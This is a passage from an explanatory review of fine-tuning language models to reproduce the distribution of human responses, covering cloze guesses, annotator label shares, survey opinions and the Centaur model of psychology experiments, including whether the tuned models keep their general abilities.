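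The order of the two distributions in the divergence matters when the model can't match people exactly. Suppose people split 60, 30 and 10, and a model gives the third option one chance in a million but keeps the first two in proportion. The divergence above is then about 1.06, while the reversed one, KL(q ‖ p), is only about 0.11. The usual loss therefore punishes a model for ignoring a minority. (Singh and colleagues write that the reversed divergence is lowest when the model gives everything to the first option. That is a mistake, since it is 0.51 there and zero when the model matches the shares.)

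### When most people are wrong

In the earlier bat and ball example, 60 of 100 people say ten cents, and we assume the other 40 correctly say five. The table uses natural logarithms to compare three models.

| Model | Ten cents | Five cents | Loss on people's answers | Loss on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the spread of answers | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Follows the majority | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 | 4.61 |
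| Good at arithmetic | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.42 | 0.11 |

The first model has the lowest possible loss on people's answers. On a hundred questions like this one, it would be 60% confident in its preferred answer every time and never right, a gap of 60 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The model that follows the majority would have a gap of 99 points, so learning the spread harms calibration to the truth less here than learning the majority answer.

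The first model can also be underconfident. If 90 of 100 people get an easier question right, it is 90% confident in an answer that is certainly correct. It would be calibrated to the truth only if answers given by 60% of people were right 60% of the time, and likewise for every other share, but nothing in the training makes that true. Rescaling the model's confidence afterwards wouldn't correct its answer to the bat-and-ball problem, because ten cents would still be its most probable answer.

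Strictly, the result applies only to prompts like those in the training data. A model that gives ten cents a probability of 0.6 when asked to imitate a participant might still answer five cents when a user simply asks for the price, but this would need to be tested.

### Next-word guesses

Eisape, Zaslavsky and Levy (2020), in *Cloze Distillation*, trained a model on the words people guess. Distillation usually means training one model to reproduce another's probabilities, and here people take the place of the other model. At each position in a text, the loss is

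L = α·D + (1 − α)·S,

where D is the KL divergence between people's guesses and the model's probabilities, and S is the surprisal of the word that actually comes next. At α = 0 this is ordinary training on the text, and at α = 1 only the guesses count. (The paper prints a minus sign between the terms, which must be a slip, since training would then make the actual word less probable.)

The guesses came from the Provo corpus, which has only about 2,700 positions to train on. The model was a small recurrent network already trained on about 100 million words of Wikipedia. Eisape and colleagues held out one of the 55 paragraphs at a time and trained on the other 54 for 100 passes. They repeated this for 21 values of α, training 1,155 models in total.

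The fit to reading times improved as α rose. When α was 0.65 or higher, adding the tuned network's surprisals significantly improved a regression that already contained word length, frequency and the original network's surprisals. The tuned surprisals also followed word frequency more closely, which may explain part of the increase in their raw correlation with reading times. Frequency isn't the whole explanation, though, because the regression already included it.

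The network learned less about the guesses themselves. On held-out paragraphs, its divergence from people was 3.74 before tuning, and afterwards about 3.8 at α = 0 and 3.6 at α = 0.65. The large version of GPT-2 scored 2.30 without tuning, so switching to a better language model would have helped far more.

For most values of α, average surprisal on the held-out paragraphs fell slightly from 8.58 bits, by roughly a tenth of a bit at most. Eisape and colleagues treat this as within the noise. The fall was largest at intermediate values of α, so guesses and text together seemed to work better than either alone. Kiegeland and colleagues later found a rise in perplexity with reading times, but there was no sign of one here.

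This is weak evidence that training on guesses is harmless in general. The held-out paragraphs came from the same small corpus as the training text, and Eisape and colleagues did not test the tuned network on Wikipedia, where it might have got worse. The ordinary next-word loss also directly protected text prediction, unlike the reward for fitting reading times. Training on the guesses may have helped simply by limiting overfitting, because after 100 passes a target spread over 15 words is harder to memorise than a single word.

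Eisape and colleagues suggested trying the method on transformers, the design behind current language models, but later studies have mostly compared models' predictions with people's guesses instead of training models on those guesses. *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (2024) concludes that off-the-shelf models still need calibrating to human predictions. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compares Pythia models with guesses for 3,085 sentence beginnings, each completed by at least 100 people. The best model gave a probability of only about 0.25 to words that three quarters of people guessed, which leaves plenty of room for training to improve the match.

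But a model that predicts people's guesses better may not predict their reading times better. Jacobs and Grobol found that larger models predicted guesses better, up to 2.8 billion parameters, the largest size they tested, whereas larger models often predict reading times worse. Guesses also correlated only weakly (0.18) with the predictions of an n-gram model that uses the previous four words, although Michaelov and Levy found that n-gram-like models predict reading times best. Jacobs and Grobol suggest that people rely more on meaning and distant context when they have to produce a word than when they read one. If so, training a large model on guesses could improve its predictions of guesses while leaving its predictions of reading times unchanged or making them worse.

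### Why guesses cannot measure low probabilities

If a word has probability p, the chance that none of N people guess it is (1 − p)^N. With 40 people, that chance is 67% for a word with a probability of 1 in 100, 96% for 1 in 1,000, and 99.96% for 1 in 100,000. The last two words differ by 6.6 bits of surprisal, but usually none of the 40 people will guess either one. To have a 95% chance of seeing the 1-in-1,000 word at least once, researchers would need about 3,000 people at every position in the text.

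A share of zero would mean infinite surprisal, so researchers have to replace it with a small positive number. Nair and Oh add one to each word's count and divide by the number of guesses plus a constant, V. With 40 guesses and V = 200, each unguessed word gets a probability of 1/240, which is a surprisal of 7.9 bits. With V = 2,000, the surprisal is 11 bits. The surprisal of an unguessed word therefore depends largely on the researcher's choice of V, and it is the same for a slightly surprising word as for an absurd one.

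Nair and Oh tested how much this low resolution matters by drawing as many words from GPT-2's predictions as there were human guesses, then recalculating its surprisals from those samples. Their results support low resolution as one reason why human guesses predict reading times less well than GPT-2 does. They also found evidence that GPT-2 does better because it distinguishes between words with similar meanings and gives more accurate probabilities to rare words.

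The same limit affects training. Words that nobody guessed add nothing to the divergence D, so D is lowest when the model gives them all a probability of zero. Minimizing D therefore raises the surprisal of the actual next word when nobody guessed it. The next-word term S counteracts this, which could explain why Eisape and colleagues got their best text prediction from a mixture of D and S.

It also weakens their claim that people can compete with large models at predicting text. They report that the actual words of the Provo paragraphs have an average surprisal of 3.99 bits based on people's guesses, compared with 6.11 bits for GPT-2. But the human figure comes from a statistical model that gives every word some probability, including words nobody guessed, and forty guesses are too few to show whether the surprisal of such a word should be 6 bits or 16.

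### Labels from many annotators

When a question has only a few possible answers, 100 people are enough to estimate reasonably well the share who would choose each one. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Datasets normally keep only the most common label. Kohli fine-tuned DeBERTa, an 86-million-parameter encoder, either on that label or on the share of people who chose each label.

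A third method, label smoothing, tested whether the extra labels were worth collecting. It takes some probability from the majority label and divides it equally among all the options, so it needs no information about who disagreed. The version in the table spreads 30% of the probability this way.

| Training target (Kohli) | Accuracy | Calibration error, majority label | Calibration error, people's shares | Correlation with human disagreement |
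|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 76.9% | 0.036 | 0.090 | 0.49 |
| Smoothed majority label | 77.4% | 0.099 | 0.050 | 0.46 |
| Shares of 100 people | 77.8% | 0.098 | 0.031 | 0.64 |

Accuracy, here the share of items on which the model's top answer is the majority label, hardly changed. Calibration to people improved greatly, while calibration to the majority label got worse. Both calibration changes follow from the training target. If people split 62, 25 and 13, a model that reproduces the split is 62% confident in the majority label, which is underconfident if the majority label always counts as correct. The second column doesn't measure calibration to the truth, because the majority can be wrong and some of these sentence pairs have no single right answer.

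Smoothing achieved much of the improvement in calibration to people with no trade-off, but it did not teach the model which items people disagree about. The last column shows the correlation between how evenly the model spreads its probability on each item and how evenly people's answers are spread. Only training on the real shares raised this correlation.

A few annotators per item provide most of the benefit. With three, the model achieved 81% of the possible reduction in KL divergence from people's answers, and with ten, 91%. Learning which items were contentious took more labels. Three annotators gave 51% of the improvement, ten gave 74% and twenty gave 89%. The advantage also held when Kohli trained the model on answers from 80 of the annotators and tested it on the other 20, so the model had not just learned the habits of one set of people.

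Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern with small classifiers that took fixed vectors from a larger model as input. Training on the shares reduced divergence from people on all three datasets. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence pairs Kohli used, but did not change significantly on judgements of politeness or on ambiguous photographs. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) also reports lower divergence from annotators after training on shares (0.36) than after training on majority votes (0.57).

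Better labels can also raise accuracy, whether or not the model learns the spread. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, had 480 people relabel images of digits, with about six people per image. The most common answer differed from the original label for about 3% of handwritten digits and 33% of artificial, deliberately ambiguous ones. The researchers therefore trained some networks on the new majority labels and others on the full spread, to separate the effect of better labels from the effect of learning the spread.

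Pavlovic and colleagues tested networks on handwritten digits that people disagreed about. Their most accurate network identified the originally labelled digit 72.5% of the time after training on the original labels, 69.8% after training on the new majority labels, and 73.7% or 74.7% after training on the spread of human answers, depending on how they counted "unsure" answers. The gain over the original labels is about the size of the variation between runs, but training on the spread gave accuracy four to five points higher than training on the new majority labels. They conclude that the spread raises accuracy, but that its main benefit is better calibration on difficult images. By calibration they mean calibration to people's answers, although a handwritten digit does have a true label, the digit its writer meant.

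There is little evidence about whether this training improves robustness, which usually means that a model keeps working on altered or unfamiliar inputs. Singh and colleagues report "improved robustness", but they mean only that the models could train for longer before overfitting. Kohli mentions a 2019 study by Peterson and colleagues, which found that image classifiers were more robust after training on the share of people who gave each answer. Neither Kohli nor Singh and colleagues ran such a test on language.

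### Survey answers

Suh and colleagues trained four base models with low-rank adapters on 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Each question came with the share of people who chose each answer in 22 groups of Americans. They then tested the models on about 500 other Pew questions, known as OpinionQA, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

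They scored the models by Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the scale of answers, to turn the model's distribution into people's. If people answered "very likely", a model is therefore penalized less for putting probability on "somewhat likely" than on "very unlikely". The table shows each model's score with the best prompt they tried and its score after tuning. Lower scores are better.

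| Model (Suh and colleagues) | OpinionQA: best prompt → tuned | General Social Survey: best prompt → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 → 0.106 | 0.206 → 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 → 0.102 | 0.194 → 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 → 0.096 | 0.175 → 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 → 0.094 | 0.160 → 0.096 |
| Equal probability for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Resampled human answers | 0.031 | 0.033 |

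Tuning reduced the distance between the models' answers and people's by 32% to 42%, somewhat less than the "up to 46%" in the paper's abstract. These improvements are large, but the untuned Llama-2 models were hardly better than giving every option the same probability. Even the best tuned model was about three times as far from people as one sample of respondents is from another.

The results also show that a method can get better at predicting the most common answer and still predict the spread of answers poorly. On OpinionQA, an earlier method called Modular Pluralism reduced the error rate for the most common answer from 73% to 56%. But its distance from the full distribution of human answers was 0.285, much worse than giving every answer equal probability.

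Tuning also helped with groups that were missing from the training data. For Llama-2-7B, it closed an average of 47% of the gap between the untuned model and resampled human answers for the 22 training groups, and about 45% for age groups the model had never trained on. The tuned model distinguished between groups rather than simply giving everyone a more typical answer. After training on only two levels of education, it reproduced a pattern across six levels that the untuned model did not, in which people with similar education disagree less.

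More data would probably help, but slowly. A quarter of the training questions gave 72% to 78% of the total improvement. Suh and colleagues extend the trend to estimate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data to get from 0.096 to 0.07.

### Answers in social science experiments

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, collected 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments, all on samples meant to represent the US population. In each experiment, researchers gave people different information to see how their answers changed. Kolluri and colleagues trained their SOCRATES models to predict a person's answer from a description of the person and what that person saw. Unlike Suh and colleagues, they started from instruction-tuned models and trained on individual answers instead of the share of people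 who gave each answer.

They trained on 170 experiments and tested on the other 40. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-14B, with OpenAI's GPT-4o for comparison. Distances are measured with answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy is 100% minus the average error as a percentage of the scale's range.

| Model (Kolluri and colleagues) | Distance from people's answers | Accuracy for individuals |
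|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.203 | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 0.161 | 73.2% |
| Qwen, untuned | 0.205 | 72.9% |
| Qwen, untuned, reasoning first | 0.166 | 72.7% |
| Qwen, tuned on people's answers | 0.151 | 69.5% |
| Qwen, tuned on contrasting pairs | 0.181 | 74.0% |
| Resampled human answers | 0.125 | – |

The main claim is that tuning brings the model 26% closer to people on new experiments, but the baseline is an untuned model that did no better than a uniform guess. Asking the untuned model to reason before answering reduced its distance from people to 0.166. The tuned model is only about 9% better than the untuned model with this prompt, which was the best one, and 6% better than GPT-4o with five examples.

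Accuracy for individuals fell as the fit to the distribution improved, largely because of how Kolluri and colleagues measured accuracy. In their example, ten men share the same description, and five answer 0, two answer 1 and three answer 2. On average, a model that draws its answers in those proportions misses by 0.92, while one that always answers 1 misses by 0.8. GPT-4o's answers clustered near the middle, with a standard deviation of 0.154, compared with 0.192 for people and 0.195 for the tuned Llama model.

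Direct preference optimisation, which trained the model to prefer one person's real answer over the answer of someone with a different background, had the opposite effect. It gave the highest accuracy for individuals but fit the distribution worse than ordinary tuning did. The cross-entropy result suggests a reason, since ordinary tuning has its lowest loss when the model matches the share of people giving each answer, whereas the contrasting pairs reward the model for telling different kinds of people apart.

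The tuned models might match people's answers slightly better than the table suggests, because Kolluri and colleagues sampled the models' answers at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely answers even more likely. At that setting, a model that had learned a 60–40 split perfectly would produce a split of about 66–34.

Predictions improved much more when the model had been trained on part of the experiment. Kolluri and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on three quarters of the experimental conditions and tested it on the rest. The distance fell from 0.219 to 0.077, or to 0.063 when the training data also included explanations written by another model. When they held out questions instead of conditions, the distance fell from 0.224 to 0.125, or to 0.114 with explanations.

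The result for new conditions is less impressive than it looks, because many experimental treatments change people's answers only a little. A model could therefore score well by repeating the distribution it saw in the other conditions. Kolluri and colleagues did not compare their model with that strategy, so it is unclear how much the model learned about the treatments' effects, which researchers would want to predict.

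### Is the model still calibrated to the truth?

None of these language studies reports whether the tuned model's confidence still matches how often it is right. Kohli came closest by measuring calibration to the majority label. Most survey questions have no right answer, but researchers could ask the models factual questions before and after tuning and compare their confidence with their accuracy. Kolluri and colleagues did not do this, and Suh and colleagues report no such check among their main results.

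The main results of those two papers also don't report how tuning affected knowledge, reasoning or the prediction of ordinary text. Eisape and colleagues did measure text prediction, but only on other paragraphs from Provo.

The models Suh and colleagues tuned change their answers according to the group named in the prompt, so they might behave normally when the prompt doesn't name one. However, the training also affected their answers on unfamiliar questions, groups and surveys. Survey researchers want this generalization, but it makes it harder to assume that factual questions are unaffected.

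## How is a model fitted to choices in psychology experiments, and does it keep its general abilities?

Unlike survey respondents, who answer each question once, participants in psychology experiments often make hundreds of choices in a row. Each choice can depend on what happened before, so a model of these choices has to learn how people respond to experience. The main example is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues built from Meta's Llama 3.1. They also tested whether the tuned model could still answer ordinary questions about science, maths and general knowledge, which the survey studies did not check.

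### From experiment to transcript

Binz and colleagues chose experiments with public trial-by-trial data that they could put into words without losing much information. For each experiment, they wrote a template that turns a participant's data into English. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the same work, includes sample transcripts. In one experiment, people choose repeatedly between four options, labelled L, G, O and U, whose payoffs drift over time. The transcript begins with the instructions, then describes each trial in a short sentence giving the key pressed and the points won. The participant in the sample tries every option once, getting 84 points from L, 90 from G, 53 from O and 24 from U, then goes back to G, gets 92, and mostly stays there, occasionally trying the others.

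Double angle brackets mark the key the participant pressed in each sentence, and only this key counts towards the loss. Training therefore teaches the model to predict what people do after seeing payoffs, but not the payoffs themselves. Psych-101 contains about 254 million tokens, or 24 per choice, so most of the text serves only as context.

The model predicts a participant's fiftieth choice after reading the first 49 and their outcomes, so it can adapt to someone who explores a lot or avoids risk.

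### Training

Binz and colleagues rounded the weights of the 70-billion-parameter Llama to four bits each to save memory. They then trained rank-8 adapters, with about 100 million parameters in total, for nearly every weight matrix.

Centaur was trained for only one pass through the data, because longer training led to overfitting. The training set contained 90% of the participants. In batches of 32 sessions, one pass comes to roughly 1,700 weight updates, which took five days on a single graphics processor. Kiegeland and colleagues, by contrast, ran 5,000 steps on far smaller collections of reading times. The loss has no KL penalty, so only the short training run and the form of the adapters limit how far Centaur departs from Llama.

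### Predicting new participants

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on about 990,000 responses from the tenth of participants they had held back. The table gives the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) for the whole test and for some of the experiments in the preprint. The last column gives results for a specialised model from cognitive science, such as prospect theory for gambles.

| Experiment | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
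|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Money now or more money later | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Choosing between gambles | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Odd one out of three objects | 0.81 | 1.14 | 0.83 |
| Predicting the weather from cues | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Horizon task (two slot machines) | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Judging grammar | 1.44 | 1.99 | 1.41 |

A score of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave the participant's actual response a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama. Tuning improved the fit in every experiment. On the choice between money now and money later, the untuned Llama did worse than a coin toss, which would score 0.69. The paper reports that Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, but the preprint's table shows two exceptions, which are in the last two rows above.

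The comparison is somewhat unfair to the specialised models. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that researchers normally fit such a model to one person's choices and test it on other choices by the same person. Binz and colleagues instead used one set of parameter values for everybody, while Centaur could adapt to each person by reading the session so far. When they had Centaur predict each response without the rest of the session, in the experiments on gambles and on delayed money, it only matched the specialised models. Its lead in those two experiments therefore seems to come from seeing the person's earlier choices, not from a better account of how people make these choices.

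The improvement depends on training with human choices. Binz and colleagues tested versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions or to reason, and none predicted participants' choices better than the original. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Nick Oh and Fernand Gobet found the same with smaller models. They also re-ran Centaur, and their scores for the individual experiments correlated at 0.994 with the published ones.

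Even training on other human data may not help a model predict choices in psychology experiments. SOCRATES, which Kolluri and colleagues tuned on answers in social science experiments, did worse than its base model on several Psych-101 tasks. Oh and Gobet suggest that learning how answers are split across a population can interfere with tracking one person's choices. But SOCRATES started from instruction-tuned models, which usually predict people less well than base models, so training on human answers may not have caused the worse results.

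### Response times

Centaur's uncertainty about a choice predicts how long people take to make it, even though its training data contain no response times. According to Hick's law, a psychological finding from 1952, the time people need for a choice grows in proportion to its entropy, the average surprisal of the possible responses. People should therefore take longer over a choice that Centaur rates 50–50, which has an entropy of 0.69, than over one it rates 90–10, which has an entropy of 0.33.

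Binz and colleagues tested this on nearly four million response times, using the logarithms of response time and entropy. A regression with Centaur's entropies accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for Llama's and 77% for those of the specialised models. These percentages include differences between groups of observations, such as faster and slower people, which the regression estimates separately, so the gap between the models is more informative than the 87%. In the preprint, which used the raw times, the figures were 58% for Centaur, 40% for Llama and 38% for the specialised models.

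This is better evidence of humanlike uncertainty than a similar result from a model tuned on times would be, because Centaur improved on a measurement it was not trained to predict. GPT-2, by contrast, predicted reading times after being fitted to them.

### Centaur as a simulated participant

All the predictions above start from a real person's record. To simulate a participant, researchers instead let the model choose, add its choice and the outcome to the transcript, and repeat until the session ends. Small differences from human behaviour can build up over the session.

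Binz and colleagues first tried this with the horizon task, in which people play two slot machines. After four choices that the experimenter dictates, they get either one free choice or six. Trying the less familiar machine is more useful with six, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur won 54.1 points on average and people won 52.8, a difference within the three-point margin that the researchers counted as equivalent. Centaur also favoured the less familiar machine about as much as people did.

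In the second test, people choose a spaceship that usually flies to a particular planet, and look for treasure when they land. Some people repeat a choice that led to treasure, while others work out which spaceship is most likely to reach the right planet. Centaur's simulated participants included both types, as well as mixtures of the two, so it had learned more than the behaviour of an average person.

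Namazova and colleagues came to a less favourable conclusion about Centaur. In one of their tests, one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the rates swap after 50 trials. Centaur predicted the next choice in a given record of choices better than an instruction-tuned Llama did. But when the models chose for themselves, Llama adapted to the swap better. Some of Centaur's simulated participants pressed the same key to the end, and others switched back and forth apparently at random. The records came from a simple learning algorithm instead of people, though people do change machines several trials after such a swap.

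They also repeated the horizon task, using real data from 31 people. People chose the better machine more often as their six free choices went on, and they explored more when they had six choices than when they had one. Centaur reproduced neither pattern. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results of Binz and colleagues, who compared total points and the overall preference for the less familiar machine, because a simulation can match people on both measures and still get the timing wrong.

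A model can predict people's choices well but simulate them poorly because people often repeat their previous choice. If someone does so 90% of the time, a model that ignores rewards and gives repetition a probability of 0.9 scores 0.33, which is better than Centaur's overall average. But if that model generated its own sequence of choices, they would not depend on which machine was winning. Centaur is less crude than this, but it was trained only to continue records made by people, so a long run of its own identical choices may make another one more probable.

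Other researchers are more optimistic. *Toward an automated science of the mind*, a 2026 proposal for automating psychological research, describes the output of models like Centaur as often hard to distinguish from human behaviour. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), Centaur simulated 25 participants for each of fifty experiments, and an AI system built theories from their choices. The researchers tested these theories on ten experiments with people, and report that theories from simulated data can carry over to humans. Those experiments consist of choices between pairs of options in random order, which may be easier to simulate than learning from rewards.

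Besides simulating people, Centaur can help researchers improve simpler models of behaviour. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts had rated. Binz and colleagues gave the transcripts to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. As a formal model, this rule scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, and found that people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. Replacing the rule with a weighted mixture of the two strategies lowered the score to 71.7, so a short formula now fitted the choices as well as Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters.

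### Did Centaur keep its general abilities?

Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with Llama on metabench, a shortened collection of six standard benchmarks. The table shows each change divided by its standard error (z), and the probability of a change at least that large if tuning had no effect (p).

| Benchmark | What it tests | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | −0.13 | 0.90 |
| GSM8K | Maths word problems | −0.53 | 0.60 |
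| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | +2.31 | 0.02 |
| Winogrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | −0.56 | 0.58 |

None of the scores fell significantly. The TruthfulQA score rose (p = 0.02), though training on people's mistakes might have lowered it. With six tests, this rise could easily be due to chance.

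The researchers also tested Centaur on CogBench, a set of seven psychology experiments for language models. Centaur scored higher than Llama on all six measures of performance, and three of the differences were significant. It also behaved more like people than Llama did on all ten measures of behaviour, such as how much it discounts delayed rewards, and five of those differences were significant. These results are limited evidence about abilities far from the training data, because Psych-101 includes versions of many of the same experiments, including the horizon task and the choice of spaceships.

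Binz and colleagues used the internal vectors of Centaur and Llama to predict brain scans of 94 people playing the spaceship game, with cover stories that were not in the training data. Centaur's vectors predicted activity better than Llama's at every layer they tested. The predictions were most accurate in the left motor cortex, and participants responded with their right hands, so part of this success may come from predicting which key they would press.

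A test further from the training data used scans of five people reading 1,000 six-word sentences. Centaur's advantage in correlation was only 0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0002 to 0.013, and it was not significant at any single layer. The result is mainly useful for showing that training on button presses did not make the model's representation of ordinary sentences any less like the brain's.

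### What smaller models lost

Binz and colleagues call the loss of humanlike prediction in post-training a form of "alignment tax", a term for abilities that a model loses when developers train it to be an assistant. Oh and Gobet found that training models to predict human choices can also weaken their other abilities. They trained models on Psych-101 in almost the same way as Centaur, with the same masked loss, single pass and learning rate, and tested eight of them on a wider set of benchmarks.

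The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points. The second column averages the six benchmarks Binz and colleagues used, including GSM8K. The planning column averages 14 tests of reasoning about actions and their consequences, and the last column averages six tests of language, logic and everyday reasoning. An asterisk marks a significant change.

| Model (Oh and Gobet) | GSM8K | Six benchmarks | Planning | Language and reasoning |
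|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | −25* | −7* | −4* | −2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −15* | −5* | −7* | −1 |
| Qwen3 4B | −5 | −3 | −5* | +1 |
| Qwen3 8B | −17* | −1 | −6* | 0 |
| Qwen3 14B | −12* | −2 | −5* | 0 |
| Llama 1B | −5* | −3 | −15* | −1 |
| Llama 3B | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Llama 8B | −10* | −2 | −3 | 0 |

Maths and planning each got significantly worse in six of the eight models. Average scores can hide these losses. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen's average across the six benchmarks fell by only one point, because small gains elsewhere partly offset a 17-point drop in maths.

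The models retained their language abilities much better. On one version of LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a story passage, all eight models improved by one to three points, and on another version scores barely changed. GPT-2 had tended to get slightly worse at this task after tuning on reading times, probably because that objective changes the probabilities of ordinary words in ordinary sentences, whereas Psych-101 trains the model only on responses in an unusual, clearly marked format. LAMBADA is the closest available comparison, since neither group's benchmarks include perplexity on ordinary text or calibration to the truth.

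Some scores on five tests of ethical judgement rose and others fell. On a test about virtues, the smallest Qwen gained 56 points and the 8-billion-parameter Llama lost 16. Oh and Gobet decline to interpret these changes. A 56-point gain in such a small model looks more like a change in its default answer than an improvement in moral judgement.

### Why do the two results differ?

Oh and Gobet think that size may explain the losses, because a large model has room for both its old abilities and the new one. That would fit Centaur, which is five times the size of their largest model. But their results support this only weakly. Among the Qwen models, the planning loss was about the same at 14 billion parameters as at 0.6 billion, and the maths loss was larger at 8 billion than at 4 billion. Larger Llama models lost less in planning, but the largest lost the most in maths.

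The smallest Llama's maths score may have fallen only slightly because it was already low. A five-point drop was statistically significant for this model but not for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen, which suggests that the Llama's standard error was smaller, as expected if its scores were close to zero.

The model family also seems to matter. At 8 billion parameters, with the same training, Qwen lost 17 points in maths and six in planning, while Llama, the family Centaur belongs to, lost ten and three. Qwen models can also lose maths ability after fine-tuning on data unrelated to human behaviour. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 fell from 46.2% to 39.7% on MATH, a benchmark of harder problems, after fine-tuning on a generated dataset.

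Oh and Gobet also used a higher adapter rank for these tests, 16 compared with Centaur's 8, which gives twice as many trainable weights for a model of the same size. Oh and Gobet trained models at five ranks from 4 to 64 but report the general benchmarks only for rank 16, so their results don't show whether a smaller adapter would have preserved maths performance. They also kept the original weights at 16 bits instead of rounding them to four, as Centaur did.

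The choice of benchmarks explains only part of the disagreement. Binz and colleagues did not test planning, so Centaur may have lost some of that ability too. Both groups used GSM8K, where the main problem is that the estimates are imprecise. The largest Qwen's 12-point drop was significant at the 0.1% level, which implies a standard error of less than four points. If Centaur's standard error was 3.5 points, its z of −0.53 corresponds to a drop of about two points, with a 95% interval from a nine-point drop to a five-point gain. Centaur probably lost less than most of the small models, but the test can't rule out a loss that would matter to someone using it for maths.

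Maths may be especially vulnerable because GSM8K requires several lines of working, while training on Psych-101 only rewards a short response, usually a single key. In *Synthesis by Design*, the fine-tuned Qwen2 also wrote shorter solutions than the original. On CoQA, which requires written answers to questions about a passage, the three smallest models in the table other than the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen lost between five and 11 points. Scores on multiple-choice tests such as ARC hardly changed. However, answer format can't be the whole explanation, because scores also fell on the planning tests, which use yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

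A lower score also doesn't prove that an ability has gone. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which small networks learned an artificial grammar, then trained on sequences that left out some of its rules. The networks soon stopped producing the missing patterns, but their ability to represent and predict them deteriorated only after much longer training. Training on Psych-101 is short, so the model may have stopped producing correct maths while keeping most of the ability behind it. If so, a little more training on worked solutions should restore most of its performance, far more quickly than it would take to teach the same maths to a model that had never learned it.

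## Does the fit extend to experiments the model has not seen?

Centaur's scores on Psych-101 measure how well it predicts the behaviour of new participants in experiments it was trained on. A psychologist planning a study needs predictions for an experiment nobody has run yet. Binz and colleagues therefore also tested Centaur on experiments not in Psych-101, some similar to the training data and others less so.

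### From a new story to a new domain

The smallest change was to the story participants read. The new game has the same structure as the spaceship game in Psych-101, but participants travel by magic carpet.

An experiment called Maggie's farm makes a bigger change by adding a third option to the two-option horizon task. Psych-101 has bandit experiments (repeated choices between slot machines or similar options) with two options and with more than three, but none with three.

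The test furthest from the training data used logic questions based on the admission test for American law schools. Psych-101 includes problems about probability and causation, but Binz and colleagues deliberately left out studies of logical reasoning.

The table gives the negative log-likelihood of people's responses, so lower is better. The last column shows what a model would score by giving every option the same probability.

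| Experiment | What is new | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic carpets | Story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Maggie's farm | Number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Logic questions | Domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | – | 1.61, with five options |

Centaur scored 0.50 on the spaceship versions in Psych-101, so changing the story seems to have had almost no effect on its score. On Maggie's farm, fine-tuning raised the probability that the model typically gave to a person's actual choice from 54% to 66%. The specialised model did little better than guessing there. Binz and colleagues note that it did not transfer well to three options, so Centaur's lead over it gives little indication of how well a model fitted to this experiment would do.

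The result for logic is much weaker. Fine-tuning improved the score by 0.27, but questions on the law school test have five options, and guessing at random would score 1.61. Centaur may therefore have predicted these answers no better than chance. The comparison is rough because the transcripts may include responses that are harder to predict, such as people's estimates of their own scores.

Some of the improvement may also come from learning the transcript format, which has nothing to do with psychology. A tuned model has learned that a double angle bracket usually introduces one of a few permitted keys, while an untuned model has to infer this from the transcript and may assign probability to other text. Knowing the format would help most in short transcripts and when the untuned model scores worse than guessing, as Llama did on logic.

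Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on six other kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games. It predicted people's behaviour well in all six, while smaller or untuned models did so less consistently.

In the Psych-201 paper, Binz and colleagues report that Centaur improved on its base model by an average of d = 0.28 in tasks it had not trained on. The standard error is 0.10, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.48. Even the low end is about as large as the harm from ordinary post-training in the same dataset (0.07 to 0.14). They conclude that post-training can make a model more humanlike with the right data. But a single average doesn't show whether the gain came from tasks much like those in Psych-101.

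### Does a larger model transfer better?

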